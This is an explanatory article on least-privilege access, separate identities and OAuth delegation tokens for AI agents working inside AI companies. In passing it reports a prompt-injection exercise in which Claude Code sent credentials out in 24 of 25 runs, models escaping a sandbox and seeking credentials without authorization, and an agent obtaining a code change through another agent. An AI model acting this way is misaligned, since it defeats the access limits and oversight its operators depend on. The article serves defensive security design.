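# Least-Privilege Access and Separate Identities for AI Agents Inside AI Companies

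## What is a non-human identity, and what does least privilege ask of it?

Least-privilege access for AI agents is a security practice in which a company gives each agent its own identity and only the access its task needs. An agent here is an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools such as a shell (a program for typing commands to a computer), a browser or an internal service. Companies that build AI models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, also use agents to work on their own code, computing clusters and internal documents. These agents need access to many of the systems that employees use. How an agent gets access, and how much it gets, determines what it can damage by mistake and what an outsider could reach by taking control of it.

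Companies were running software under its own accounts long before AI agents existed. Security specialists call such an account, or the credential that opens it, a non-human identity. The rules for managing these identities are easy to state, but companies often break them. Whether AI companies do better, and give their internal agents less access than the staff who run them, depends on how they apply rules developed for much simpler programs.

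### Authentication, authorization and credentials

Authentication verifies that someone is who they claim to be, and authorization grants an identity access to particular things. A hotel clerk authenticates a guest by checking their face against the passport photograph and their name against the booking. The clerk then authorizes the guest by handing over a key card that opens only room 412 and the gym, until noon on Thursday. A guest whose identity has been verified still may not enter room 413, and a thief who picks up the card can enter room 412 without showing a passport.

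Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove an identity to a computer system. A password is a secret string that a person types in. An API key is the equivalent for programs, a long random string that one program sends to another with each request. An identity system issues a token after a successful login, and the token usually carries an expiry time and a list of permitted actions. Administrators also bundle permissions into roles, such as "may read billing records", so that they can give the whole bundle to anyone whose job requires it and take it back when the job changes.

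A service account is a non-human identity that an administrator sets up for one program or job. For example, a company might have a program that copies a customer database to backup storage at three every morning. Nobody is awake to type a password, and the program has to keep working after the engineer who wrote it leaves the company, so it logs in under its own account with a key read from a file. An employee's login often requires a second proof, such as a code on a phone, which the backup program can't provide. Unless the company adds other checks, anyone who has the key can do everything the program can do.

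### The principle of 1975

The principle of least privilege governs how much such an account should be able to do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it sixth among eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. Under this principle, every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It has included programs from the start, so it applies to software without being extended.

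The main reason for least privilege is to limit the damage an account can do through a bug, a mistake or theft. Security staff now call the most damage a failure could do, given the access held, its blast radius. The second reason is that least privilege makes misuse easier to investigate. If somebody misuses a privilege that only three programs hold, an auditor has only three programs to examine. For example, a backup program may need only to read one database and write to one storage location. Under the principle, it should be unable to delete anything, read the payroll or create new accounts.

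MITRE, an American non-profit, includes running an operation with more privilege than it requires in its public catalogue of software weaknesses. It says this creates new flaws or makes the consequences of existing ones worse. For day-to-day administration, the Cabinet Office's guidance *Principle of least privilege* tells British government teams to define roles, give each role only the permissions its normal work requires, and set up a process for people to request changes.

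A companion principle in the 1975 list explains why the dull instructions so often fail. A program should start with no access and receive each permission explicitly, because excess permissions are harder to notice than missing ones. When a program lacks a permission it needs, it stops working and someone soon complains, but an unneeded permission can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

### How service accounts go wrong

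The usual reference for these failures is the Non-Human Identities (NHI) Top 10, published in January 2025 by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which is known for ranked lists of security risks. *Introducing the OWASP NHI Top 10* (Skverer, 2025) says that contributors from five security companies ranked each risk by how easily an attacker could exploit it, how bad the worst case would be, how common the weakness is and how hard it is to spot. They used breach data, industry reports and their own experience. The order is therefore expert judgment, and at least some of the experts work for companies that sell remedies. The failures themselves are easy to find in public incidents.

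Excess access is fifth on the list. Working out exactly what a program needs takes time, so engineers with deadlines grant broad roles instead. The Hacker News' *OWASP NHI Top 10* (2025), a contributed article that promotes one vendor's product, describes an attack on Microsoft by the hacking group Midnight Blizzard, in which a test application had high privileges in the production environment, where the real data are kept. The article lists the case under another entry, the failure to keep test and production environments separate, but that failure would have mattered far less if the application had held only the permissions it needed for testing. The article also cites a finding by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, that excess privilege caused 37% of security incidents involving non-human identities.

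Long-lived secrets are seventh on the list (a "secret" is a credential that software holds), and they do the most harm when combined with the second entry, leakage. In an example again from Microsoft, a token's long life and broad access turned an ordinary mistake into a serious exposure. The company's AI staff accidentally exposed the access token in a public repository on GitHub, the code-sharing site. According to The Hacker News, the token stayed active for over two years and gave access to 38 terabytes of internal data.

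Such slips are common. GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked credentials, counted nearly 29 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, according to Aembit's *OWASP’s Top Security Risks for Non-Human Identities and How to Address Them*. Many leaked secrets also stay valid for years. Of those exposed in 2022, 64% still worked in early 2026. GitGuardian's report a year earlier put the share at 70%, according to Identra's *What is the OWASP Non-Human Identity Top 10?* If the two reports tested comparable sets, only about six in every hundred secrets were disabled in the year between them. All three companies have a commercial interest in the problem, but the pattern fits SE Radio's *Dwayne McDaniel on the Engineering Challenges of Secrets Management* (2026), which finds that long-lived credentials are a recurring cause of recent attacks on software suppliers.

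Improper offboarding, the failure to remove an identity that is no longer needed, ranks first. When an employee leaves, the personnel department tells the administrators, who close the account, but no personnel department keeps track of service accounts. Someone creates one for a project, the project ends, and the account stays. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Decommissioning Orphaned and Stale Non Human Identities* cites a breach at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, in which attackers got in through identities that should already have been removed. More than half of organizations have no formal process for retiring such accounts, according to The Hacker News.

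The tenth entry covers the reverse case, in which people use accounts meant for software. Suppose an engineer finds that the backup program's key opens a database that her own login does not, and on a busy weekend she uses it to fix something by hand. The log shows only the backup program, so if records go missing that weekend, nobody can tell from it who was responsible. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP NHI Top 10*, a newsletter's summary of the list, gives similar scenarios from OWASP, such as administrators logging in with service account credentials and team members sharing one token. An AI agent that works under an employee's login also makes the log unclear, because its actions are recorded as the employee's.

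The large number of non-human accounts makes these problems harder to fix, though how large is uncertain. None of the published ratios of non-human to human accounts is reliable enough to use. They differ more than tenfold, several come from vendors, and GitGuardian's *OWASP Top 10 Non-Human Identity Risks* gives one without explaining how it was calculated.

### The standard remedies

The first remedy is an inventory that records what each account is for and which person is responsible for it, because a company cannot restrict or retire accounts it doesn't know it has. The named owner matters more than the list itself, since without owners nobody is responsible for acting on what the inventory shows. According to Resilient Cyber's summary, OWASP also recommends a standard procedure for reviewing every identity tied to an employee who leaves or an application that shuts down, with as much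 of the review automated as possible.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage from leaks because they soon expire. For example, the automated pipelines that test and release software used to hold a permanent key to the company's cloud account, often in a configuration file. A pipeline can instead request a new token for each run, so a thief who finds an old token in a log can't use it.

A program with no permanent secret needs another way to prove its identity to get the token. One solution is workload identity, in which the infrastructure confirms the running program's identity. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone, is a standard for giving each running process, container or service its own identity. An issuing service checks properties of the requesting process, such as where it runs, then gives it a short-lived certificate or signed token. *AI Identity* (Otsuka,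 Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the certificate proves which process is communicating but doesn't guarantee what that process will do next.

Permissions can expire too. Standing access stays on even when nobody is using it, so an engineer who needs the production database for an hour a month is a target all month. Under just-in-time access, an identity receives special permission only when a task requires it and loses it afterward. Entro Security's *Practical Takeaways from the OWASP Securing Agentic Apps Guide* calls this "least privilege in time". Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* gives two familiar, small-scale examples, the Unix command "sudo" and the Windows prompt that asks before a program makes administrative changes. Both lend a user administrator rights for a single job.

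Revocation means taking away access before it would have expired. A system that stores approvals to save time will keep accepting one after an administrator has withdrawn it, unless something clears the stored copy. Revoking a program's access partway through a job can also leave the job in a worse state than either finishing it or never starting. Short lifetimes help with the first problem, because a stored approval expires on its own, but they do little for interrupted jobs.

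These measures are established and well known, but companies fail to carry them out because there are so many accounts and the work takes patience. Resilient Cyber rightly calls the phrase "enforcing the principle of least privilege" deceptively simple for an organization with thousands of identities spread over several login systems.

### The assumption that agents break

Least privilege presumes that somebody can write down what a program needs. For the backup program, this is tedious but possible. An engineer reads the code and grants access to the one database and one storage location it uses. The program does the same thing every night, so an attempt to read payroll data would be a sign that something has gone wrong.

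Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why a computing job slowed down overnight. The agent may read the job's logs, notice an error from a storage system, look up that system's settings, and finally find a code change that a different team made the day before. Nobody could have listed these steps in advance, because each depended on what the previous one turned up. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes the sequence of an agent's tool calls as emerging while the model works through its material. Some of that material, such as retrieved documents or the output of other tools, may come from people the company has no reason to trust.

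Whoever sets an agent's permissions in advance must guess what access it will need. If they grant too little, the agent gets stuck; if they grant too much, it holds access the task never needed. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, South (2025) states that authorizing a flexible agent in advance conflicts with least privilege. Asking a person to approve each new step avoids the guess, but South expects people to face thousands of such requests and start approving them by reflex, which would in effect give the agent standing access.

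Surplus permissions are also more dangerous when an agent holds them. A service account's fixed code never uses them, so they mostly sit unused unless an attacker gains access. An agent can find a surplus permission and use it because it helps finish the job. Permissions can be unsafe together even when a task needs all of them. Muruaga gives the example of an agent that may read confidential documents and send external email. A task can legitimately require both, and no check that looks at one request at a time will block the agent from reading a document and then emailing it out.

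Employees, like AI agents, choose their steps as they go, and no administrator can list in advance every file an engineer will open in a day. Companies handled this long ago by giving staff roles with broad access, much of it standing, and relying on judgment, training and the threat of dismissal to keep them from using all the access they have.

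## Why might an AI agent need less access than the employee who runs it?

The simplest policy is to give an agent the same access as the employee who runs it, since companies already trust their staff with broad access.

### The case for parity

If an engineer can read forty code repositories and restart two services, an agent working with her permissions can do only those things. It might restart the wrong service, but she could make the same mistake, and the company accepted that risk when it gave her the access. The company also doesn't have to write a second list of permissions or guess which systems the agent will need.

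Parity also keeps a person accountable for the result. The company checked the engineer's background, trained her and can dismiss her. In the guide *Zero risk isn't the job*, Anthropic's deputy security chief accepts this reasoning for agents that employees run at their own keyboards (Clinton, 2026). In his view, the employee is as accountable for what such an agent does as for anything else she does with her credentials.

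Narrower access also prevents agents from doing some useful work. An agent that can read a failing service's logs but can't restart the service has to wait for somebody who can. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company would have refused a year earlier to give Claude, its AI model, enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine there, and Anthropic credits it with making developers more productive. Anthropic doesn't quantify the gain, and it sells the products it is describing, but an agent that can finish a job is plainly more useful than one that keeps stopping. Clinton also warns that employees whose requests for access are turned down connect agents anyway, leaving the company with agents it can't monitor and usually can't switch off.

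### What an employee's access takes for granted

An employee's permissions suit someone who works at human speed, because much of the protection for internal documents comes from how slowly a person reads them. Suppose the engineer's login opens 200,000 documents and she reads about twenty a day. Reading them all would take her 10,000 working days, or roughly forty years. A group of agents with the same login might copy them all in an afternoon.

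She could write a script to copy the documents herself, but she probably won't, because she knows how it would look and wants to keep her job. Nobody can fire an agent or take it to court. The company can still punish the employee, but that threat prevents harm only if she is watching the agent closely enough to step in. Clinton supports parity only up to this point. He writes that accountability becomes ambiguous when an agent uses a person's identity in systems that the person isn't watching.

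Agents are also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document and the agent follows them when it reads the text. An agent that reads thousands of outside pages gives attackers many chances to do this. Anthropic reports that on a Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went.

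People fall for tricks too, and one of Anthropic's own tests offers some support for giving an agent the same access as the employee who runs it. In February 2026, during a security exercise, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt read like routine setup instructions, but one step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing.

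Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs of the prompt. Twenty-five contractors would probably have been less consistent, because they would differ in experience and suspicion, and the first to object could warn the others. Copies of a model have the same training and weak points, so a prompt that works on one will probably work on most. The test used only one prompt, so it can't show how often copies fail together like this.

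Copies may also read the same material. Anthropic's staff posted the malicious prompt to discuss it in Slack, their internal chat service, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff added a marker string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

An agent can cause trouble without an attacker by taking a step nobody requested. Clinton describes an agent that helps Anthropic's engineers respond to incidents. It could read system logs, post in Slack and draft a report, but it could not edit code. In November 2025 the company moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed none of its tools, permissions or instructions. During an incident soon afterward, the agent identified the cause before any engineer arrived. It then messaged a second agent, which could write code, and asked for a fix. A person reviewed the change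 before it went live.

This episode ended well, and Anthropic has since made such exchanges a regular part of its incident work. But it undermines the claim that an agent can reach only what its permissions list, because this agent got a code change by asking another agent for it. The change of model matters just as much. Employees rarely become much more capable overnight, so a company can judge what someone will do with a set of permissions and expect that judgment to hold for a while. Clinton advises setting limits on access and actions without relying on what today's model seems unable to do.

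### The comparison with insiders

Clinton calls an agent that drifts from its user's intent "indistinguishable from an insider attack". An insider is someone who already has legitimate access, such as an employee who steals files or one whose account an outsider has taken over. Defenses against outsiders don't help, because the login is valid and each action may be within the rules. Security specialists had to develop separate methods for this problem, work that Clinton dates to 2019–2022.

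Clinton's main concern is response time. He cites a 2026 report by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, which found that organizations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident. An agent can do in minutes what would take an employee a week, so a response that takes days comes too late. He wants insider-risk teams that can respond to agents in minutes.

The comparison accurately describes what an investigator sees in the logs, but it is less reliable for predicting how long an agent incident would last. The 67 days come from insider incidents in general, not from cases where a company had to stop an agent. A malicious employee may hide what she did and has legal rights that slow an investigation, while a company can record everything an agent does and shut it down without a hearing. Containing an agent should therefore be faster, provided someone notices the problem and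 can tell which agent caused it. Limits on access matter most before anyone notices.

### Expected damage

A simple formula helps to separate what access limits change from what they leave alone:

Expected damage per day = tasks per day × chance of a harmful act per task × damage per act

The number of agents Anthropic runs is a starting point for estimating the number of tasks. In September 2026, the company released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a set of statistics on its own use of AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives "over 30,000" for the company.

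The other numbers in this example are invented. Assume that each of the 30,000 agents completes ten tasks a day, and that one task in a million includes a harmful act:

30,000 × 10 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.3 harmful acts per day

That is about one harmful act every three days, or 110 a year. If the company took 67 days to contain each incident, about twenty more would begin before it had contained the first. An employee who completed ten tasks a day at the same error rate would commit one harmful act every 100,000 days, or about 270 years.

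The true rate could be far from one in a million. The nearest published figure is for Anthropic's monitor, which checks agents' actions before they take effect. Mint reports that in August the monitor analyzed more than one billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. That comes to at least 21,000 blocks, or nearly 700 a day. The block rate isn't the rate of harmful acts, since a monitor can stop harmless actions and miss dangerous ones, and a single task may involve many decisions.

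If, again using invented figures, a harmful act costs $1 million on average when the agent has all of the employee's access, then 0.3 harmful acts a day cause an expected $300,000 in daily damage. If the agent can reach only what its task needs and the average cost falls to $50,000, the expected damage falls to $15,000 a day, though the number of harmful acts stays the same. Least privilege limits the damage an agent can do when it misreads a request or follows a planted instruction. Making those failures less likely takes other measures, such as better training. Anthropic makes the same distinction, writing that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood of failure while the potential damage grows with capability and access.

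The formula leaves out how its two terms can affect each other in practice. Anthropic has seen Claude models break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them, to complete a task. OpenAI has disclosed six incidents from a six-month period in which its models behaved in unexpected or concerning ways, and according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, these included models seeking credentials without authorization. An agent that runs into a limit may look for a way around it, so a tight limit could prompt some harmful attempts that a loose one would not.

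Someone who favors giving agents the same access as employees could reasonably reply that the 300,000 daily tasks also produce 300,000 tasks' worth of useful work. On this view, if a company accepts some risk per task from an employee in return for her work, it should accept the same risk per task from an equally reliable agent, however many copies the company runs.

The reply works for averages, but a company also has to survive its worst day. An average of 0.3 harmful acts a day could mean one every few days, or none for 1,000 days and then 300 in a single day, after a faulty model update or because hundreds of agents read the same poisoned document. A company can clean up after scattered harmful acts, but 300 at once might overwhelm it. If each agent can reach only what its task requires, even 300 simultaneous failures leave most of the company's systems untouched.

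Narrow access should also disrupt an agent's work less than an employee's. An employee moves between many jobs in a week and would lose hours asking for permission each time. An agent often starts with one task, which suits just-in-time access. It will still lose some work when its access turns out to be too narrow. On balance, even an agent as reliable as the employee who runs it could warrant less access than she has.

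### Five measures of access

Clinton applies least privilege to agents and calls this "least agency". Access can be narrow in several ways, so comparing agents with staff requires more than one measure. The table compares an invented engineer with an invented agent she uses to investigate slow computing jobs.

| Measure | The engineer | Her agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whose identity is used | Her own | An account that belongs to the agent |
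| Which systems are reachable | Her own team's | The logs of every team |
| Which actions are allowed | Reading, editing and deleting | Reading only |
| How long access lasts | As long as she has the job | One hour |
| What needs another person's approval | Releasing code | Any access beyond the logs |

The agent can take fewer actions than the engineer, has access for less time and can do less without approval. It can reach more systems, though, because it can read other teams' logs, which she can't. Such trades are often sensible. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change live systems. But if another team's logs contain passwords or customer records, the agent's wider reach could matter more than its inability to delete anything.

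Time limits also need care. An agent that has administrator rights for ten minutes has less access over a year than an engineer who holds those rights permanently. But during those ten minutes it has just as much access as she does, and it can get far more done.

Requiring approval limits an agent more than its operator only if the operator can act without approval. Many companies require a second engineer to review every code change, whoever wrote it. Applying that rule to agents keeps a useful safeguard, but in this respect it gives them the same access as staff.

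A separate identity makes it easier to set different limits for an agent and the engineer who runs it. It doesn't by itself reduce what the agent can do, because an administrator could give the agent's account more permissions than any employee has. If the agent uses the engineer's login instead, the systems it contacts apply her permissions, but the company can still give it less access than she has by confining it to a sandbox that reaches only a few of those systems.

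## Whose identity should an agent act under?

An engineer's agent can act under her identity, under a credential that names both of them, or under its own identity. With borrowed credentials, the agent uses the engineer's login or keys, which identify only her to the systems it contacts. With delegated access, its credential names her as the person who granted the access and the agent as the one using it. The agent can also have its own account, like the backup program's service account, which doesn't name her.

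| | Borrowed credentials | Delegated access | The agent's own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appears in the log | The engineer | The engineer and the agent | The agent |
| How to cut the agent off | Change her credentials, which interrupts her work too | Withdraw the agent's permission to act for her | Disable the agent's account |
| Who answers for the result | The engineer | Unclear if she isn't watching | The account's owner, if it has one |
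| What the agent can reach | Everything she can, unless a sandbox blocks it | Some or all of what she can | Whatever an administrator grants, including systems she can't open |

Suppose the engineer resigns while her agent is halfway through a week-long job. If the agent uses her credentials, it loses access when an administrator closes her account, and the job fails. If it has its own account, it keeps running, which is useful if her team still needs the job and dangerous if nobody remembers the agent. Delegated access should end when she leaves, but it will do so only if every system that accepts the agent's credential registers her departure.

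Many companies use a worse arrangement than any of these. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Gravitee, which sells software for managing connections between programs. Only 21.9% of the organizations treated agents as independent identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys and others let agents inherit human credentials. If five agents and an old script all use one key, nobody can tell from the log which agent acted or who started it.

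### OAuth and token exchange

Delegated access usually relies on OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account without their password. A travel app, for example, might search a user's email for flight confirmations. If she gave the app her email password, it could read everything, send messages and lock her out. With OAuth, the app sends her to the email provider's authorization server, where she logs in and decides whether to let the app read her mail. If she agrees, the server gives the app an access token, which it presents whenever it reads a message. She can withdraw the permission later without changing her password. Inside a company, the authorization server is typically part of the identity system that employees use to log in.

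An agent often needs a new token in the middle of a task, for a service that nobody had in mind when the task began. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard that engineers know as RFC 8693, set out how a program can trade one token for another. If the engineer's agent is investigating slow computing jobs and needs to read some logs, a full exchange has four steps:

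1. The agent's software sends the authorization server a "subject token", which represents the engineer, and an "actor token", which represents the agent. It can also name the service it wants to reach and the actions it wants to take there.
2. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this engineer. Her token can help, because it may carry a "may_act" claim naming who is allowed to act for her.
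3. If the server approves, it issues a new token for the log service. The new token can allow less than the engineer's, and it can expire quickly. In one of the standard's examples, it lasts 60 seconds.
4. The agent presents the new token to the log service, which checks it and decides whether to return the logs.

Only the subject token is required. If the agent's software leaves out the actor token, the server can't name the agent as the actor, which Jones and colleagues call impersonation. The log service then can't tell the agent from the engineer. Even when the software sends both tokens, the server's administrators decide whether the new token names both parties. A company can therefore use token exchange throughout its systems and still have logs that show only employees.

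### What the log shows

Many tokens are short pieces of text that list facts, called claims, and carry the server's signature so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. "Sub" is short for subject, the person or program that the token is about, and "aud" is short for audience, the service that should accept it. Real tokens also include an issuer and an expiry time, among other claims. An impersonation token for the engineer's agent might contain these two:

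```
{
  "aud": "https://logs.example.com",
  "sub": "engineer@example.com"
}
```

A delegation token for the same request adds an "act" claim, short for actor:

```
{
  "aud": "https://logs.example.com",
  "sub": "engineer@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "job-agent@example.com" }
}
```

Suppose the log service records that someone downloaded 40,000 files at 3:12 on a Sunday morning. If the agent used the impersonation token, the entry names the engineer. An investigator would have to consider whether she was stealing data, someone else had her password, or she had left an agent running overnight. The authorization server may have kept its own record of the exchange, and some tokens carry a "client_id" claim that identifies the software that requested them. But South considers such an ID uninformative as an agent's identity because it doesn't distinguish agents from ordinary programs.

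With the delegation token, the entry shows that the job agent downloaded the files using the engineer's authority. The investigator can check the agent's own records for anything else it did that night, and can cut off its access without cutting off the engineer's. The entry doesn't show whether the engineer wanted those files or whether the agent was following an instruction that an attacker had planted. If a thousand copies of the agent share the name "job-agent", it also doesn't show which one downloaded the files. South recommends adding details such as the model and its version to an agent's identity, and logging which instance acted.

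Naming the agent as well as the engineer also affects what the agent may do. A service that receives only the engineer's name has to apply her permissions, within the token's limits. If it receives both names, it can require that the engineer and the agent each have permission. It could let her open files containing customer records but refuse them to any agent acting for her. The authorization server can also restrict which actions an impersonation token covers and how long it lasts. The company then has to set the right limits on every token when issuing it, since the service can't apply a separate rule to agents.

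Token exchange makes revocation less reliable. Jones and colleagues describe each exchange as a one-time event that doesn't tie the old and new tokens closely together. If an administrator cancels the engineer's token, the token that her agent obtained with it may keep working until it expires. A company can build a way to pass on the cancellation, but the standard doesn't provide one. South suggests that identity systems send security alerts as soon as they withdraw access, and that some credentials allow only a fixed number of operations. Limiting operations makes more sense for agents than a time limit alone, because an agent can do so much in ten minutes.

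South also distinguishes revoking an agent's credentials from removing its identity. Canceling a compromised agent's tokens stops its current session, but its account and permissions may still exist, and whoever took control of the agent might be able to use them to get new tokens. For an agent with its own account, the full remedy is to delete the identity from every system that recognizes it, as a company does when an employee leaves.

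### When one agent asks another

Agents also pass work to each other. If the job agent asks a coding agent to fix the fault it has found, the coding agent can exchange the token it receives for a new one. The authorization server can record the handover by placing one "act" claim inside another:

```
{
  "aud": "https://code.example.com",
  "sub": "engineer@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "coding-agent@example.com",
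    "act": { "sub": "job-agent@example.com" }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" claim names the coding agent, which is making the current request. The inner one names the job agent, which had the task before the coding agent. A longer chain would have more nested claims, with the earliest agent in the innermost one.

Jones and colleagues require a service to ignore the inner names when it decides whether to allow a request. It may consider the engineer, the coding agent and the token's other main claims, but earlier actors are "informational only". Suppose the company has barred the job agent from changing code. The token shows that the job agent was involved, but under the standard the code service can't refuse the request for that reason. The company has to intervene earlier, for example by stopping the job agent from sending instructions to the coding agent.

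The restriction is reasonable, because a service has no standard way to check that the history is complete. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving or validating the path from one exchange to the next. They propose six formats for recording the path, which differ in how much of it they disclose. Until companies adopt something like this, the inner names are useful to an investigator but a weak basis for granting or refusing access.

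A token can't record a request that one agent sends to another as an ordinary message. In November 2025, Anthropic's incident-response agent used Slack to get a second agent to write a code fix. According to Clinton, staff later reconstructed the events from logs that included the agent's written reasoning. If a coding agent follows instructions from a chat message under its own account, the code service's log will show only the coding agent. In the Gravitee survey, only 24.4% of organizations said they had full visibility into communication between their agents.

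### The case for naming both

South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation, published in October 2025, recommends that agents act under delegated authority instead of impersonating users. South's main argument is that logging an agent's actions as its user's creates a "black hole for accountability and forensics". The proposed remedy is a token that identifies both the user and the agent, usually in the "sub" and "act" claims.

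Companies don't need to rewrite all their old systems to do this. South describes a gateway that sits in front of a service, reads both names, records them and checks the request against the company's rules. If the service is too old to process such a token, the gateway can swap it for the simple key the service accepts. The service's own log will then lack the agent's name, so the company has to protect the gateway's records and make sure agents can't reach the service by another route.

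Agents that operate a browser are harder to identify. When an agent clicks through a website in the engineer's logged-in browser, the site receives requests from her session, with no "act" claim. South says that such agents in effect impersonate people on screen and that services can hardly tell them from human users. A company could have excellent delegation tokens for its APIs and still be unable to see what its agents do through web pages.

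South considers existing OAuth tools adequate when an agent works inside one organization while its user is present. Many internal agents at AI companies meet the first condition, because the company runs the authorization server, the services and the agents, so it doesn't have to persuade another firm to trust its tokens. The second condition is harder to meet, because agents often work long after the user has turned to something else. South gives the example of an agent that spends weeks setting up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits. A token that ends with the user's session would expire before the agent finished, so the agent needs a lasting identity of its own. An attacker who captures that identity can also use it for weeks.

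Otsuka and colleagues are less optimistic. After reviewing about 80 sources, they concluded in April 2026 that no existing technology or regulation closes five gaps in agent identity, and that more engineering alone won't be enough:

- Nobody can verify an agent's intent. Its credentials stay valid after an attacker's instructions have changed what it is trying to do.
- No deployed protocol can prove, three or four handovers into a chain, which person authorized a particular action.
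- Copies of an agent can share a credential, so a valid credential doesn't establish that only one agent is using it.
- Organizations enforce rules on agents they can't observe, and strict rules drive some employees to run agents where nobody is watching.
- Checking credentials cryptographically for a very large number of agents takes computing power, and nobody has established how much.

Otsuka and colleagues' conclusion is most persuasive for agents that cross company boundaries. Inside a single company, the authorization server can record every exchange and give each copy of an agent its own name, so the problems of long chains and shared credentials look more like unfinished engineering than fundamental limits. Otsuka and colleagues themselves report that Block, a payments company, already runs a system in production that combines OAuth with separate identities for running programs. The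 gap concerning intent remains in every arrangement, because a hijacked agent will have a valid token whether the token names the engineer, the agent or both.

### The state of the standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has several drafts on agents that act for users. Anyone can submit a draft, so the existence of a draft doesn't mean the IETF supports it. Drafts expire after six months unless renewed.

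Two early proposals have lapsed. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025), which expired in February 2026, proposed that the authorization request identify the specific agent, so that a user would agree to that agent and not just to the application running it. South cites this draft as an example of proper delegation. *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025), which expired in April, proposed another way for agents to obtain tokens on behalf of users.

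*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), the draft that has advanced furthest, explains how to apply existing standards to agents, including OAuth and the workload identities described earlier, rather than introducing a new protocol. One of its six authors works at OpenAI, and the others work at Amazon's cloud division and four security and identity companies. When Otsuka and colleagues assessed the draft in April, it was an individual submission whose security section still read "TODO Security". By September, an IETF working group on workload identity had adopted it and replaced it with the group's own draft, according to the record for Kasselman and colleagues. Adoption commits the group to working on the text, which may still change a great deal.

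Other drafts address details that RFC 8693 left open. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) observes that existing standards don't represent the actor consistently across token types or indicate what kind of actor it is. A service may therefore be unable to tell from the "act" claim whether the actor is an agent, an ordinary program or a human administrator. The IETF's *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, a first version by individual contributors, combines several OAuth extensions to cover user consent and chains of agents. NIST, the American standards agency, also has a project on agent identity. For now, a company that wants both names in its tokens can use RFC 8693, but it has to settle many of the details itself.

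### Anthropic's objection to the middle

Clinton shares this concern about accountability but reaches a different conclusion. He writes that everything Anthropic deploys belongs at one of two ends of a spectrum. At one end, an agent runs under a service account with no human identity attached and does one job for the business, such as sorting support tickets or reviewing code. At the other end, an employee at her keyboard uses an agent under her own credentials. In between are agents that use a person's delegated identity in systems she isn't watching. Clinton warns that in those cases "ambiguous accountability is how incidents become unexplainable".

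South's paper, published nine months before Clinton's guide, recommends the arrangement Clinton distrusts. The blog post *Standardize act across assertion grants and JWT access tokens* recommends it too, and argues that the facts about who is acting for whom must be "explicit protocol data, not institutional memory". It also proposes tying a token to a cryptographic key held by whoever presents it. Otherwise, a thief who copies a delegation token can use it, and the log will attribute the thief's actions to the agent.

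Clinton is right that putting two names in a token doesn't settle who is responsible. Suppose an engineer starts an agent on Monday with a delegation token, and on Thursday night it deletes another team's data. The log correctly records that the agent acted with her authority, but her manager could blame her for starting it, the team that built it, or the administrator who let agents delete data. With a service account, an owner can accept responsibility before the agent starts work. If the engineer is at the keyboard while the agent runs, she at least has a chance to stop the deletion.

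Relying on the two ends of Clinton's spectrum is a problem because an agent can move between them without anyone changing its credentials. If an engineer starts an agent under her own login and goes to lunch, the agent is now in the middle of the spectrum, but the log will look the same as it did when she was at her desk. A service account's log entries don't show which employee asked for the work. An explicit delegation token would help an investigator in both cases, although it couldn't show whether the engineer was paying attention.

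Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work, is hard to place at either end. Clinton puts it at the human end because an employee directs it, but he also says that it increasingly runs in the cloud. Anthropic describes a version that runs on the user's computer and keeps her credentials outside the agent's virtual machine. This is closer to delegated access than to using her login, because the agent gets a token that covers one session, allows less than her own credentials and can be revoked separately.

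Clinton wants a company's monitoring to distinguish an agent's actions from its user's, which is also South's main reason for delegation. Cowork does this by sending the company a record of each tool the agent uses and the user's identity. These records come from the agent's own software, so they can include details that aren't in a token, such as the exact instruction the agent sent to a tool. But they cover only agents whose software produces them. A service that requires delegation tokens can identify any agent that contacts it in the approved way. Clinton acknowledges that Cowork's activity doesn't yet appear in the formal audit logs Anthropic offers customers.

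Anthropic's engineers haven't settled the question either. They ask whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of the user and inherit her permissions, and they suggest the answer may be "a blend of the two". One workable blend would give every agent its own identity and add the employee's name when the agent works at her request. Scheduled jobs would run under the agent's identity alone, with a named owner. The company would also need a written rule about who is responsible for an agent that its user has left running, since no token format can settle that. This would keep the records that identity specialists want and partly answer Clinton's objection.

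### Agents that many people share

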